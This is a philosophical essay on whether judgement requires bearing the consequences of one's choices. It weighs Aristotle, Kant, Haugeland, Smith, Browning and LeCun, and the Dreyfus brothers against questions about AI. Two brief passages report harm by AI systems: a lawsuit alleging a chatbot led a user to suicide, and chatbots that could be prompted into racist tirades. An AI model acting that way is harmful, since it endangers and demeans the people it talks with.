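# Whether judgement requires bearing the consequences of one's own choices

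## What judgement is, and three ways of bearing consequences

Judgement is the ability to decide well what to believe or do when rules and facts alone do not settle the case. Philosophers have distinguished it from knowledge since antiquity, and many people think it grows out of living with the results of one's own decisions. This idea now matters for AI, because if judgement comes from bearing consequences, a system to which nothing good or bad can happen may know a great deal and still have no judgement. Critics reply that a decision-maker needs information about how choices turn out, but can get it without suffering for any of them. The dispute is hard to settle partly because "bearing consequences" can mean at least three things.

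### A discharge and a relapse

Suppose a hospital doctor must decide whether to send home a seventy-four-year-old man who lives alone and is recovering from pneumonia. His temperature has been normal for two days and he meets every item in the hospital's discharge guideline. He also seems a little slower to answer than he was yesterday, which the guideline doesn't cover. She discharges him. Five days later an ambulance brings him back, much sicker than before.

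If she hears of the relapse, she has outcome information, which is news of how a choice turned out, whether or not the result was good or bad for the chooser. If she lies awake over it, she bears a felt cost, which is a result that is bad for the chooser and that the chooser experiences as bad, for example as pain, loss, guilt or regret. If a tribunal can call her to explain herself, she has answerability, which means that others can demand that the chooser explain a choice, repair it or take punishment for it.

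Each of the three can easily occur without the others, though they often occur together and talk of "living with" a decision tends to treat them as one. If the doctor reads the man's name on the hospital's monthly list of readmissions and feels nothing, she has the information but has not suffered for her choice. If instead she changes hospitals the next morning and never learns what became of him, she may lose sleep for weeks over his slow answers without finding out whether she was right. A tribunal can punish a doctor who feels no guilt, and it can also punish one who chose well. If the man picked up an unrelated infection on the bus home, the discharge may have been correct, and both the guilt and the hearing would push her towards the wrong lesson.

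The doctor can also learn from good outcomes. If forty other patients went home that month and recovered, she can learn at least as much from them about where to set her threshold as from the one who came back, without suffering any harm herself. The patient who came back with pneumonia bore the heaviest consequence of the discharge. Anyone who holds that doctors learn judgement by bearing consequences must therefore mean second-hand ones, such as guilt, a damaged reputation or the loss of a licence to practise.

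### What knowledge leaves out

The classic text on the gap between knowledge and judgement is a short chapter of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* on *phronesis*, translated as "prudence" or "practical wisdom". Aristotle observes that young people become good at geometry and mathematics, yet nobody seems to find a prudent youth. He explains that prudence concerns particulars as well as universals, and that people become familiar with particulars through experience, which takes more time than the young have had. They can learn mathematics without this experience because its objects exist by abstraction.

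Aristotle illustrates the point with food. Someone who knows only that chicken is healthy will probably make people healthy, while someone who knows that white meat is healthy but not which meats are white will not. So a deliberation can go wrong in two places. The doctor might wrongly think that newly slow patients relapse more often, or she might be right but fail to notice that this patient is slow. Aristotle compares the noticing to perception, like seeing that a figure is a triangle. He also advises people to heed the unproved opinions of the old and experienced, because he thinks experience has given them an eye.

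In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle says this experience is built from memories, such as that a remedy helped Callias when he had a certain disease, and also helped Socrates and many others. The person gaining the experience knows what happened to other people's bodies. Years alone are not enough, either. Near the start of the *Ethics*, Aristotle says that a student can be immature at any age if he lives and pursues things on the basis of his feelings. In the prudence chapter, he says that the young have no conviction about philosophy or physics and "merely use the proper language", and people now say much the same of chatbots. But on his account the young lack experience, and he does not require in any of these passages that the experience hurt.

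Immanuel Kant reached a similar conclusion through a regress argument. In *The Analytic of Principles*, a part of his *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), he calls the understanding the faculty of rules, and judgement the faculty of telling whether a given thing falls under a given rule. Any rules for judgement would themselves take judgement to apply. Suppose the hospital adds a rule to keep the patient in if his slowness is "marked". The doctor must now tell whether this man's slowness is marked. Another rule could define the word, but she would have to apply that one too. At some point she has to recognise that the case fits without a further rule. Kant concludes that judgement is a talent people can practise but can't be taught. A physician, a judge or a ruler may know the rules well enough to lecture on them and still misapply them.

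Kant offers two explanations for the stumbling. The man may lack the natural gift, which Kant thinks cannot be remedied. In a footnote, he calls this lack stupidity and adds that it is often found in learned people. Or the man may have had too little training through examples and actual practice. Kant says that examples sharpen judgement, but he worries that they also weaken a person's grasp of the general rule. He calls them the go-cart of judgement, after the wheeled frame in which small children learned to walk. Actual practice may well have bad consequences for the person practising, but Kant does not say that these consequences train judgement, and examples need not involve any.

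Kant's own plan for moral education shows how much examples can do to develop judgement. Merritt (2011), in *Kant on Enlightened Moral Pedagogy*, reconstructs it from the *Critique of Practical Reason*. The student takes cases from historical biographies and decides whether each action accords with duty, and with which duty. He then considers whether the person acted for duty's sake. Later he meets the example of someone who chooses to be honest under threat of death, a consequence the student himself does not face. Merritt notes that these exercises leave the student a spectator at first. He admires the honest man and wishes to be like him, but does not yet see the good as something for him to bring about. On Merritt's reading, he gets past this as his own judgement matures and he sees that the good he approves in others must be his end too. A defender of the consequences view could fairly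 point to the spectator problem, but Kant's remedy is to change what the student aims at, without requiring him to suffer harm.

Modern virtue ethicists still stress experience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003), practical wisdom characteristically comes only with experience of life, and well-meaning adolescents lack a sense of what an action is likely to do to the people involved, which is again information about outcomes. A personal stake also gets in the way of their judgement, because they tend to weigh an action's disadvantage to themselves against its honesty or justice, which a wise person would not do.

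### The argument in steps

The thought that a person must pay for judgement therefore needs some other support. Writers on AI state it often. Marc Spranger, an adviser on organisations and culture, puts it plainly in De Gruyter's *Uncopyable?*: people learn judgement by acting and by "carrying the consequences of our actions", while AI has no biography that failure could alter and cannot lose trust, reputation or sleep. Written out as premises, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

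1. Judgement comes from living with one's own choices.
2. Living with a choice means bearing its consequences, which is more than learning what they were.
3. Only something for which results can be good or bad can bear consequences.
4. No result is good or bad for an AI system.
5. So an AI system cannot get judgement in the way people get it.
6. There is no other way to get it.
7. So a system that bears no consequences has no judgement, however much it knows.

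Premise 1 sounds like Aristotle, and has some of his authority behind it, as long as "living with" means only having experience. Premise 2 then narrows the meaning. The doctor who reads her monthly list without emotion gains experience in Aristotle's sense but doesn't meet the requirement in premise 2, so the narrower meaning needs a separate argument.

The argument depends mostly on premise 6, which usually goes unstated. The fact that people get something in one way does not show that it is the only way. People once became immune to measles only by catching it, but vaccines now give them immunity without the illness. An engineer can also copy a trained system, and the copy will decide as the original does without having been through anything itself. People can't be copied this way, so we rarely have to separate the question of how someone acquired judgement from the question of whether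 she has it.

Spranger himself is not strict about having to bear consequences. He credits *Oliver Twist* with teaching readers to weigh motives, though they don't suffer the hunger it describes. He adds that books are not enough and that practice matters most in the end, but Kant asked for practice too.

Colby Nesbitt, a senior manager of employee listening at Netflix, gives a more careful statement in Variance Explained's *Heavy is the Head*. She argues that people who say AI lacks judgement run several complaints together, and she sorts these into judgement as knowledge, as conviction and as accountability.

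She concedes that much of what people have called judgement was knowledge gained through exposure. A veteran of twenty-five years had seen more doomed reorganisations and bad hires than an analyst with three years' experience, but she thinks AI can now show anyone those patterns in seconds. AI still misses some context, such as the pause in a meeting that means nobody agrees, but she expects that gap to close.

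She uses "conviction" to mean lessons learned in the body. Her blood ran cold when she found an error in an analysis the morning after a decision was made, and her stomach dropped before she told someone they had lost their job. This is felt cost. Her account of learning to read bodily signals of a shaky prediction comes close to what the neurologist Antonio Damasio calls somatic markers. These are bodily feelings, learned from past outcomes, that mark an option as good or bad before a person chooses it. She says these experiences made her less sure of herself. She also concedes that a machine without a body might arrive at something functionally similar by another route, and that more data may solve this problem too.

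She makes no such concession about accountability. Even if driverless cars were far safer than human drivers, people would want someone to answer for it when a driverless car killed a pedestrian. She recalls that in Roman law a judge who gave an improper or corrupt verdict had "made the case their own" and had to repay the injured party.

The concession about conviction seriously weakens the argument. If another route to the same result is possible, premise 6 may be false, and the argument no longer gets from "bears no consequences" to "has no judgement". That leaves Nesbitt with answerability, but her case for it concerns what other people want after a decision has gone wrong, and she allows that AI may well outperform humans at the decisions themselves. Her Roman example also counts partly against her. It shows a legal system that made judges pay, but a judge was deciding somebody else's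 case until he did wrong, and only then did it become his own.

### Three claims, and what would count against them

People who say that judgement requires bearing consequences may be making any of three claims. Each claim needs different evidence, but in much of the argument over AI, people defend one with evidence for another.

The acquisition claim is that a decider can develop judgement only by bearing consequences. A single clear counterexample would refute it, such as a doctor who trained entirely on other doctors' cases, learned how each patient fared, never lost sleep or faced a complaint, and then discharged patients as well as her colleagues do. Clear counterexamples are hard to find among adults, because a defender can reply that the doctor had already suffered for her mistakes elsewhere in life and applied what she learned to medicine. Human evidence can therefore more easily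 refute the claim about a particular field (that one must suffer for medical mistakes to judge medical cases) than the claim about judgement in general. A system with no life outside its training would make a cleaner test, if both sides agreed that nothing was at stake for it. A weaker claim, that bearing consequences helps people learn because they attend to what hurts, may well be true and is compatible with all such counterexamples, but it doesn't rule out judgement in machines.

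According to the exercise claim, judging well on a particular occasion requires having something at stake on that occasion, whatever the decider has faced in the past. Suppose a hospital in another country sends the doctor an anonymous chart and asks whether the patient should go home. She will never hear what happened, and nobody will hold her to her answer. If she does as well on such charts as on her own patients, the exercise claim is false. If she does reliably worse, that is some support for it, but she may simply have spent less time on the charts, and something other than a stake could make her put in the effort. Stakes might also do harm. A doctor who has just faced a tribunal may keep every patient in hospital, including those who would be better off at home. The exercise claim can be false even if the acquisition claim is true, since the doctor may have needed the sleepless nights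 to become good but now read strangers' charts well without them.

The constitutive claim is that nothing counts as judgement, however good the decisions, unless the decider has something at stake. Tax Research UK's commentary *AI does not care and it is hard coding neoliberalism* (2026) gives a blunt version as opinion, saying that judgement requires care, context, responsibility and democratic accountability, that AI does not care, and that AI therefore cannot exercise judgement. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith develops the claim more fully, arguing that AI systems only "reckon", meaning that they calculate and match patterns over representations.

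No track record could refute this. If a machine discharged ten thousand patients with fewer mistakes than any doctor, the defender would call it superb reckoning. One can only argue about the concept, starting with the anonymous chart. Most people would say the doctor exercises judgement in reading it, although she will bear no consequences. The defender can answer that she cares about patients, including this one, and so has something at stake. That is a reasonable answer, but it changes the subject a little, because "having something at stake" now means caring how things turn out, and a person can do that without bearing any consequence of the choice.

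Another objection is that it may not matter whether a decision counts as judgement. Cox (2026), a law professor at Fordham, describes a "Better Decision Argument" that defenders of machine decisions make in law, which holds that people have a right to a better decision but no separate right to a human one. The man with pneumonia might agree, since he wants to go home if and only if he is well enough. But the argument concerns what people can demand and does not show that a machine's better decision is an act of judgement, so a defender of the constitutive claim can accept it and keep the definition. The constitutive claim alone, however, gives no reason to expect errors from the machine, such as sending the wrong patient home.

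### Two ways of separating knowledge from judgement

Defenders and critics both say that knowledge and judgement can be separated, but they mean different things. Defenders mean that someone can have knowledge but lack judgement, like Kant's learned physician, and they think the same is true of AI. Critics mean that someone can exercise judgement using knowledge they did not gain by living through the events, as Kant's student does when he appraises a man he has only read about, or a doctor does with a stranger's chart.

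Both can be true at once, and probably are true of people. The physician can fail on cases he has lived through many times, and the student can correctly assess a danger he has never faced. People can have knowledge without judgement, or the reverse, but this favours neither side on the question of machines. To use the physician as evidence, someone who thinks judgement requires bearing consequences would have to show that he judges badly because he hasn't borne the consequences of his mistakes. Kant attributed the physician's failure to a lack of either natural talent or practice.

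## Haugeland and Smith: a machine that does not care

The best-developed argument for the constitutive claim comes from John Haugeland and Brian Cantwell Smith. In 1979 Haugeland, an American philosopher, asked what a computer would need to understand an ordinary story, and concluded that it would need to care about something. Forty years later Smith, a philosopher of computing at the University of Toronto, based his distinction between reckoning and judgement on Haugeland's work. Their example is a machine that reads a story or plays a game but to which nothing matters, including whether it does either well.

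### What a reader needs

Haugeland's essay "Understanding Natural Language" was aimed at the AI of its day, in which programmers wrote facts and rules of inference by hand. He chose language as the test because nobody can understand a text without understanding its topic. According to Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes on the essay, his criterion was whether the machine can use a text to answer the questions that competent people could answer from it.

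Haugeland distinguished four kinds of "holism", or ways in which a reader needs some larger whole to make sense of a part. The simplest is the holism of intentional interpretation, which he explained with chess. As Lemelin (2025) explains in *Haugeland's understanding*, someone who wants to show that an unfamiliar device really plays chess must say which of its behaviours count as inputs and outputs, give a consistent way of translating them into moves, and then let a sceptic play against it. An output makes sense as a queen move only if the earlier outputs make sense as the moves that led to this position.

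The sentence "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet" illustrates common-sense holism. Grammatically, "it" could refer to the coat or the bathtub. A reader picks the coat because she knows what people do with wet coats. Almost any piece of everyday knowledge could matter in this way, and she has to draw on it afresh with each sentence.

Haugeland illustrates situation holism with a story about a man called Khoja, who looks down a well, sees the moon in it and decides to rescue it. He throws in a hook, which snags on a rock. He pulls until the hook breaks loose and he falls on his back. He then sees the moon in the sky and is proud of his good work. The story never mentions a reflection, so the reader has to work out what is happening and keep it separate from what Khoja thinks is happening. Detective novels depend on the same skill, since only the whole plot shows which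 early details mattered.

The fourth kind is existential holism, which Haugeland thought the deepest. His main example is a friend who kept a white rat that followed her around campus. One day a dog frightened the rat, and it ran so far up the leg of her jeans that any movement might have crushed it. "Very sheepishly", she let down her jeans and pulled it out, and the passers-by applauded. Haugeland thinks most of the humour comes from her embarrassment. German has several words for "sheepish", some closer to simple or stupid and others to bashful, and he says a translator could choose correctly only by appreciating that the incident was embarrassing. A being can be embarrassed only if it has a sense of itself that is important to it and that events can compromise.

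He makes the same point about guilt with a joke. Ralph asks Lucifer why he got kicked out of heaven. Lucifer sits on a rock and has Ralph praise him for hours, until Ralph gets bored and suggests that they take turns. "That's all I said," Lucifer sighs. The joke works because Lucifer passes off a cataclysmic betrayal as a small slip, and readers know from their own smaller misdeeds how tempting that is.

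A programmer could hope to meet the other three requirements by supplying more rules, more background knowledge or a better grasp of plot, but the fourth concerns the reader. Someone who has never cared who she is can't care about guilt or folly either, and Haugeland held that only a being who cares in this way can read. This is why he said that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn". He also rejected the idea that engineers could master ordinary English first and leave literature for later, because he thought everyday conversation was just as full of pride and shame. But he was describing machines "at present", and did not say that no machine could ever care. *Giving a Damn* (2016), a volume of essays on his work, takes its title from his remark about computers.

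Haugeland's computer lacks the capacity to feel bad consequences. But the translator who picks a German word for "sheepish" doesn't risk anything by picking it, and she may be working anonymously on a book that nobody will check. She only has to be able to feel embarrassed, which she was before she opened the book. So the essay doesn't support the exercise claim. It gives some support to the acquisition claim, if people can learn what embarrassment is only by feeling it. Even then, the embarrassment need not follow from their own choices, since a child can learn a lot about it when her father sings loudly at the school gate.

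### Language models and the first three holisms

Haugeland wrote about programs that struggled to work out what "it" meant in a sentence about leaving a raincoat in the bathtub because it was wet. Lemelin concedes that today's language models appear to meet all of Haugeland's conditions for the first three holisms. He reports that ChatGPT correctly says that the raincoat is what was wet, and explains that a wet bathtub would give no clear reason for leaving a coat in it. He also notes that AI researchers, including the long-standing sceptics Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, conceded in 2023 that language models had overcome the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common-sense reasoning about ambiguous sentences.

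The translation test for the fourth holism now looks vulnerable too. A model trained on many descriptions of awkward moments might well pick the German for "bashful" just from clues in the rat story, such as the lowered jeans and the applause. If it did so reliably, someone who agrees with Haugeland could either give up the test or say that the model chose the right word without understanding the story. Lemelin's position commits him to the second answer. That protects the claim about understanding, but he can no longer use the translator's choice of word as evidence for it.

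A machine that plays a game is a less revealing case than one that reads, because formal games such as chess are self-contained, as Haugeland (1981) himself points out in *Semantic engines*. A fire in the building does not change the position on the board, and there are no "judgment calls" about what the position is or whether a move is legal. In politics and courtship, by contrast, almost anything could turn out to be relevant. The rules of chess therefore exclude the borderline cases for which Kant thought people need judgement.

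A player must still choose among the legal moves, and machines do this very well. AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. *Desire homuncularism*, the summary of a talk on artificial agency, lists AlphaGo among systems that intuitively don't "really care" and have no "skin in the game". DeepMind trained it partly on the results of games it played against itself, so it had plenty of information about outcomes, but as far as anyone can tell it didn't suffer when it lost. That information was enough for it to play Go well. Haugeland's defenders can accept this fairly comfortably, because a Go player never has to work out whether something outside the board matters.

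### Smith on reckoning and judgement

Smith set out his view in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which he dedicated to Haugeland, and summarised it in Scientific American's *What’s Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*. He starts from Thomas Hobbes's maxim that reason is "nothing but reckoning". Smith uses "reckoning" to mean manipulating representations that a system receives as input. The AI of Haugeland's day reckoned by long chains of inference over a few closely related variables, as in the proof that Socrates is mortal. Deep learning makes short inferences over very many weakly related variables.

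Smith says the second method works better because the world does not come already divided into objects and properties. People have to "register" it, his word for parsing it into things and features, and how they do so depends partly on their interests, culture and projects. A doctor registers an old man's slow answers as a possible symptom, while a stranger on the phone might register them as rudeness. Deep learning keeps much of the detail that a label leaves out. A system that classifies an X-ray as showing lung cancer can also capture the tumour's density and shape, which may matter for the choice of drug.

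Smith argues that judgement requires registering the world in ways that suit the circumstances. To do that, a system must be able to tell appearance from reality, and must defer to reality when its representations conflict with it. Since no model of the world is complete, the system must also be ready to find fault with its own way of dividing up the world.

Smith then adds a different sort of requirement, that the system must have something at stake and be "vulnerable" to threats in the real world. It must also care about the things it thinks about and, in Haugeland's phrase, give a damn. The article offers little argument for this step. The book states the requirement more fully in a passage that the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, a friend of Smith's for over thirty years, quotes in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, a tribute written after his death. In that passage, Smith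 requires that there be right and wrong for the system, and that the "difference must matter, to it".

When a system misrepresents where a cup is, its users can call that a mistake. The argument seems to be that it is also a mistake for the system only if the system cares about getting the cup's location right, and that the system can care only if things can go badly for it. The last step is the most open to doubt, because it seems possible to care about the truth without being under threat. A retired mathematician may care a great deal whether a proof is sound, though she won't be harmed either way.

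### The coffee cup and the child

Smith's main example is a cup of coffee on his desk. If it appeared to jump two inches into the air by itself, he would not believe that it had. He would suspect that he had blinked, that someone had jostled the desk, that he had drunk something other than coffee, or that there was an earthquake. Since impossible things don't happen, he would take the apparent jump as evidence of a mistake and try to find it.

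This is good thinking, but it is hard to see what the threat contributes. Smith relies on a belief about cups and a list of other explanations. Suppose he thinks the chance of a cup leaping unaided at a given moment is one in a trillion, and the chance of an unnoticed knock to the desk is one in ten thousand. If either would look the same, then after the glimpse the knock is still a hundred million times more likely than the leap. Anyone who does the calculation gets this result, whether or not she has anything to lose. Engineers build similar checks into navigation software, which does not need to fear a crash to carry them out. If a satellite reading implies that a car has travelled two kilometres in the last second, the program can discard the reading and keep its earlier estimate.

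Smith could fairly reply that the program rejects bad readings only within a scheme its engineers chose. It represents the world as positions and speeds, and will never check whether those are the right things to track. Smith says that when the impossible seems to happen, the whole scheme may be at fault. An engineer can write a program that switches to another model when its errors persist, but she has to supply the alternatives or a method of generating them. Smith denies that any finite stock of models will cover everything relevant.

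That shows a need for open-ended revision but does not explain why vulnerability should help with it. Smith's best available answer draws on his account of registering. The world contains endless discrepancies, most of which are not worth considering. A discrepancy is worth repairing because it affects somebody's interests or projects. A system with no interests of its own must therefore rely on ours to sort the discrepancies.

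This is a good argument, but it may be enough for a system to borrow someone else's interests. The doctor who notices the old man's slowness judges what is relevant by *his* interests, since he is the one who could relapse. She may do this because she cares about him, but what is relevant depends on his health and would be the same for anyone trying to keep him well. An engineer can train a system to attend to whatever bears on patients' health, and if the system goes wrong in strange cases, that could be because the training conveyed those interests badly. Smith would have to show that borrowed interests always fail to guide a system in some cases where its own interests would succeed.

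Smith makes a similar point about instructions with the childcare example. Adults leave children with other adults, he says, because a child in charge might allow a catastrophe and then protest, "But I did everything you said!" Nobody can say everything that is important. This is close to Kant's point that applying rules for judgement would itself require judgement.

But the example fits badly with the claim that judgement requires having something at stake. A ten-year-old would have plenty at stake if she were left with her baby brother. She loves him, would be horrified if he got hurt, and knows her parents would be furious. Her parents still don't leave her in charge, because she doesn't know enough about what babies do. Smith's defender could say that the child who protests was committed to the instructions, while a good babysitter is committed to the baby and departs from the instructions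 when the baby's safety requires it. That seems right, and it gives a reason to want decision-makers who aim at the right result. But the girl could be hurt as badly as any adult, so the difference between them cannot be vulnerability.

### Dispassionate judgement

Smith also calls judgement "dispassionate", which seems to conflict with the demand that a judging system care. Mitchell explains that he means fair, unbiased and open-minded, and that he wanted this combined with commitment to the world in what he called a "dispassionate passion". The two are compatible if the caring is directed at the right object. A doctor can care a lot about whether her patient is well enough to go home and still weigh the evidence impartially. Caring probably helps her weigh it better, since she will take the trouble to look again at his chart.

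Vulnerability is harder to fit into Smith's definition of judgement, which requires the judge to be dispassionate. A doctor who fears a tribunal has a reason to keep a patient in hospital that has nothing to do with his health, and she must set that reason aside to judge dispassionately. So on this definition, a personal stake in the decision is at best something a good judge has to overcome.

Smith's defender can answer that perhaps judgement requires only a being for whom things can go well or badly, and who therefore knows what it is for something to matter. Such a being would not need to have anything at stake in the case at hand. This is the most charitable reading, and it matches what Haugeland requires of his translator. It also covers the retired mathematician, who is mortal and has known disappointment even if the proof can't hurt her. But on this reading Smith gives up the exercise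 claim. People who say a decision-maker must have something to lose on each decision, so that she takes care over it, cannot cite him in support.

### Whether the claim is true by definition

In a passage that Mitchell quotes, Smith defines judgement as "dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action", appropriate to the situation. Given this definition, one can argue that present AI systems lack judgement because judgement includes commitment and these systems are not committed to anything. The second premise is a claim about machines, and someone could dispute it. But the argument does not require examining any decision a machine has made, so no track record could refute it. The constitutive claim may therefore be true only because of how its defenders use the word "judgement".

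Smith can reply that he took his meaning from ordinary usage. In his Scientific American article he appeals to what people have in mind when they say that someone "has good judgment", a capacity they try to instil in their children and a standard to which they hold adults. This reply has some force, since people rarely use the phrase to praise skill at arithmetic. But ordinary usage is looser than his definition. People will say that a burglar showed good judgement in choosing which houses to rob without meaning that he was ethically committed.

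Smith also presents judgement as an ideal, and people often fall short of it. A doctor who ticks her way through the discharge guideline at the end of a double shift is doing something close to reckoning, even though she could suffer for it later. If many human decisions are like hers, we can't conclude that a machine decides worse than the person it would replace just because it only reckons. We would have to compare how often each of them gets it wrong.

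A better defence is that the definition contains a prediction. Smith thinks that commitment to the world is what enables a thinker to cope when its categories fail, so he should expect systems without it to fail in circumstances their makers did not foresee. Mitchell quotes him as "terrified" that people will rely on reckoning systems "in situations that require genuine judgment", a fear that makes most sense if he expects the systems to fail there. Read this way, the claim is informative, but it could be refuted by a machine that kept performing well in such situations. A defender has to choose between making this prediction and holding to a definition that no track record could refute.

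Testing the warning requires knowing in advance which situations call for judgement, and Smith does not say how to tell. Without a criterion, people will tend to call a task reckoning once a machine can do it. This may already have happened. Mitchell counts gold medals in mathematics competitions, complex computer code and even fluent conversation as achievements of reckoning. But in 1979 Haugeland used the understanding of ordinary language as his test of machine intelligence, because he thought it could not be separated from caring.

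Mitchell makes a claim that others could check. She says that however much data engineers train a system on, there will always be situations the data doesn't cover, and that AI cannot yet deal with these reliably. She illustrates this with a Sesame Street book in which Grover tours a museum that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world, and finds a last door, marked "Everything Else", that leads outside. Her claim about performance may well be correct, but it is evidence for Smith's view only if the failures come from not caring, and a lack of relevant experience would explain them just as well.

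### Additive and transformative accounts

Lemelin's defence of Haugeland does not depend on machines failing. He contrasts two kinds of account of understanding. On an "additive" account, a machine comes to understand when engineers add enough to it, such as more data, parameters or modules. He thinks many critics of AI are additive too, because they suppose that a machine could have everything a human reader has except one extra feature, such as a sense of self. On a "transformative" account, which he adapts from the philosopher Matthew Boyle, caring changes the nature of all the other abilities. Boyle had argued that reason makes human perception a different kind of perceiving, rather than animal perception with reason added.

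Lemelin holds that the model and the person may produce the same sentences but are not exercising the same ability. He rejects the common suggestion that both could be reading by different means, just as birds and aeroplanes both fly by different means.

To explain why, he reads Haugeland's essay through the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, on whom Haugeland later wrote. Heidegger used "care" (*Sorge*) for the way a person's own existence is always an issue for her. She finds herself in circumstances she didn't choose, she is absorbed in present routines, and she looks ahead to what she might become. Lemelin matches each of these to one of Haugeland's holisms. Common sense is inherited from the past, the fixed rules of a game belong to the present, and grasping a situation involves looking to the future. In a being that cares, he argues, none of the three can exist without the others.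 He calls their unity existential holism, so an engineer could not reach it by completing the first three and then starting on a fourth.

When Haugeland writes about death in Heidegger, he means the collapse of a way of life and of the self that goes with it, which he separates from the death of the body. The stakes in this account therefore differ from those described by writers who find their source in living bodies. His model is the scientist who gives up a discipline that no longer works, though she loses her professional identity with it. It is odd to credit this heavy loss for her good judgement, because it was her best reason to cling to the failing theory. Someone whose career did not depend on the theory could have dropped it sooner.

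Haugeland answers that a responsible person holds herself free to take her commitments back, but doesn't do so "easily or casually". New theories usually run into trouble early, and a scientist with nothing invested might abandon a good one at the first bad result. So investment may make people usefully stubborn. It is less clear whether they need to feel a potential loss to be stubborn in this way, since a research group could also agree beforehand on how much contrary evidence it will require before giving up a theory.

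The transformative account is coherent, but it makes the claim about caring even harder to test. If the model's sentences can match a person's without showing understanding, no sentence it produces could show that Lemelin is wrong. He does say that the indifference of language models has practical effects, and cites a lawsuit in which a mother says a chatbot led her son to kill himself. To use this as evidence, he would have to show that the chatbot replied as it did because it did not care, rather than because its makers had trained or supervised it badly.

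In *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) argues that an AI system can be an accountable agent if it is committed strongly enough to the relevant norms, and that researchers can determine empirically whether it is. He proposes that a capacity for "meta-reflection" towards a goal is both necessary and sufficient for such a commitment. If he is right, researchers could test the second premise of the short argument against AI judgement, and a machine might one day satisfy Smith's definition. Smith would probably reply that a system can pass this test and still not care, but he would then need to explain what caring adds.

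### Conforming to norms and being bound by them

In *AI Chatbots Don't Care About Your Social Norms* (2023), the philosopher Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, apply the question to everyday conversation. They ask why people so rarely say the wrong thing when there are so many ways to do it. They answer that people both conform to social norms and are bound by them. People punish norm-breakers with gossip or avoidance, and are trained in childhood to feel shame when caught in a lie. A person who says something vile may lose friends and work.

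Chatbots, they argue, conform loosely to norms because they predict how conversations go, but they have no reputation to defend and feel no shame. A small change in the prompt could therefore start a racist tirade. This explanation combines feeling the consequences of one's choices with being answerable for them, and unlike Lemelin's account, it makes a prediction about behaviour. They had the chatbots of early 2023 in mind, so their examples are dated, but they also expected programmers to keep falling behind because nobody can foresee every way of being wrong. Browning (2024) continued the argument in *Personhood and AI*, which Lemelin cites among the papers holding that language models fail to understand because they lack sociality.

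Their description of how ChatGPT works suggests another way to get the same behaviour. Human evaluators rated its answers, and the company used the ratings to make some kinds of answer more likely than others. This process gives the system information about what people disapprove of and changes its behaviour without any shame, and the reputation at risk is the company's. A model might also learn what happens to people who break a norm. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates whether language models can anticipate who will enforce a norm and how, for example by public shaming or imprisonment. A model could become very good at this without having anything to fear from either punishment.

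*Norm Participation Grounds Language* (2022) similarly distinguishes "norm conformance", which developers train models for, from "norm participation". But it defines participation as the ability to appeal to shared standards when challenged and to repair misunderstandings. This conversational skill is a considerably weaker requirement than shame. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes a similar but wider split among philosophers. Some hold that a sufficiently complex system could in principle have the capacities that moral agency requires, while others say that current systems lack consciousness or the ability to act for reasons.

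Browning and LeCun remark that even self-interested jerks tend to stay in line to avoid being shamed. This is probably true, and it shows that penalties can produce decent behaviour in people who don't care about decency. But it makes their argument harder to combine with Smith's. The jerk has a lot at stake and is bound by the norm in Browning and LeCun's sense. By Smith's standard he still lacks judgement, because he is committed to his reputation and not to getting things right.

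## Dreyfus's learner: skill built through emotional involvement

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician there, made a claim about how people acquire judgement, rather than about what it is, as Smith did. They held that a learner becomes expert only if her successes and failures affect her emotionally. This is a version of the acquisition claim in which the consequence that matters is emotional pain, although the brothers thought she needed elation as well as remorse. They described people learning to drive, nurse or play chess, so others can check the claim against such people and against machines that have learned to play games.

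### From rules to a chosen plan

In *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*, Stuart Dreyfus (2004) starts with the novice, who follows rules about features anyone can pick out. A learner driver shifts into second gear when the speedometer needle reaches 10. A new chess player gives each piece a fixed value and exchanges pieces whenever she gains value by it. These rules soon fail. A heavily loaded car stalls if the driver shifts too early, and a stronger chess opponent will give up a valuable piece to lure the novice into a bad position.

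The advanced beginner has met enough real cases to recognise things that no rule or list of features defines. When driving, she shifts up when the engine sounds as if it is racing. In chess, she can see that a king's side is weak. Dreyfus thinks she can learn this while emotionally detached. If something goes wrong, she can tell herself that she wasn't given good enough rules.

At the third stage, competence, the learner notices so much that she can't attend to all of it. She copes by choosing a plan and ignoring whatever doesn't matter to it. A chess player who decides to attack the enemy king stops worrying about the pieces she loses elsewhere, and if she has mistimed the attack she will almost certainly lose the game. She can't choose her plan by following a rule, because there are more kinds of situation than anyone could list. The result now depends on her own choice, and she feels responsible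 for it. A successful attack makes her euphoric, and she feels a mistake "in the pit of the stomach". A driver who takes a bend too fast and starts to skid is shaken, even if he comes to no harm.

The proficient performer no longer has to choose a plan, because the situation brings one to mind. A proficient driver approaching a bend on a wet day feels that she is going too fast, but still has to work out whether to brake or ease off the accelerator. An expert lifts her foot by the right amount without deliberating. Dreyfus says that years of involved experience have divided the situations she knows into ever finer classes, each with its own response. He cites an estimate that an expert chess player can distinguish about 100,000 types of position.

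He also reports an experiment in which Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, played at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at about one a second. Kaplan still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. This suggests that an expert can find good moves with almost no attention left for analysis, though the experiment tested only one player. It doesn't show how Kaplan became so good, or whether he had to suffer over lost games to do so.

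Dreyfus allows that an expert in an unfamiliar situation goes back to calculating. So on his account, emotional involvement mainly builds skill at the kinds of cases a person has met many times. But Smith thought judgement was most needed in cases where the familiar categories fail.

### Why a detached learner would stop at competence

Suppose a competent chess player attacks too early and loses. Dreyfus thinks that if she feels the loss as her own doing, she will learn directly from the feeling. Good and bad emotional experiences strengthen the ways of seeing a position that succeeded and inhibit those that failed, until she no longer needs the rules. If she stays detached, she will look for a rule for when to wait. No set of rules covers every position, so she will keep adding rules and never learn to see at a glance what matters.

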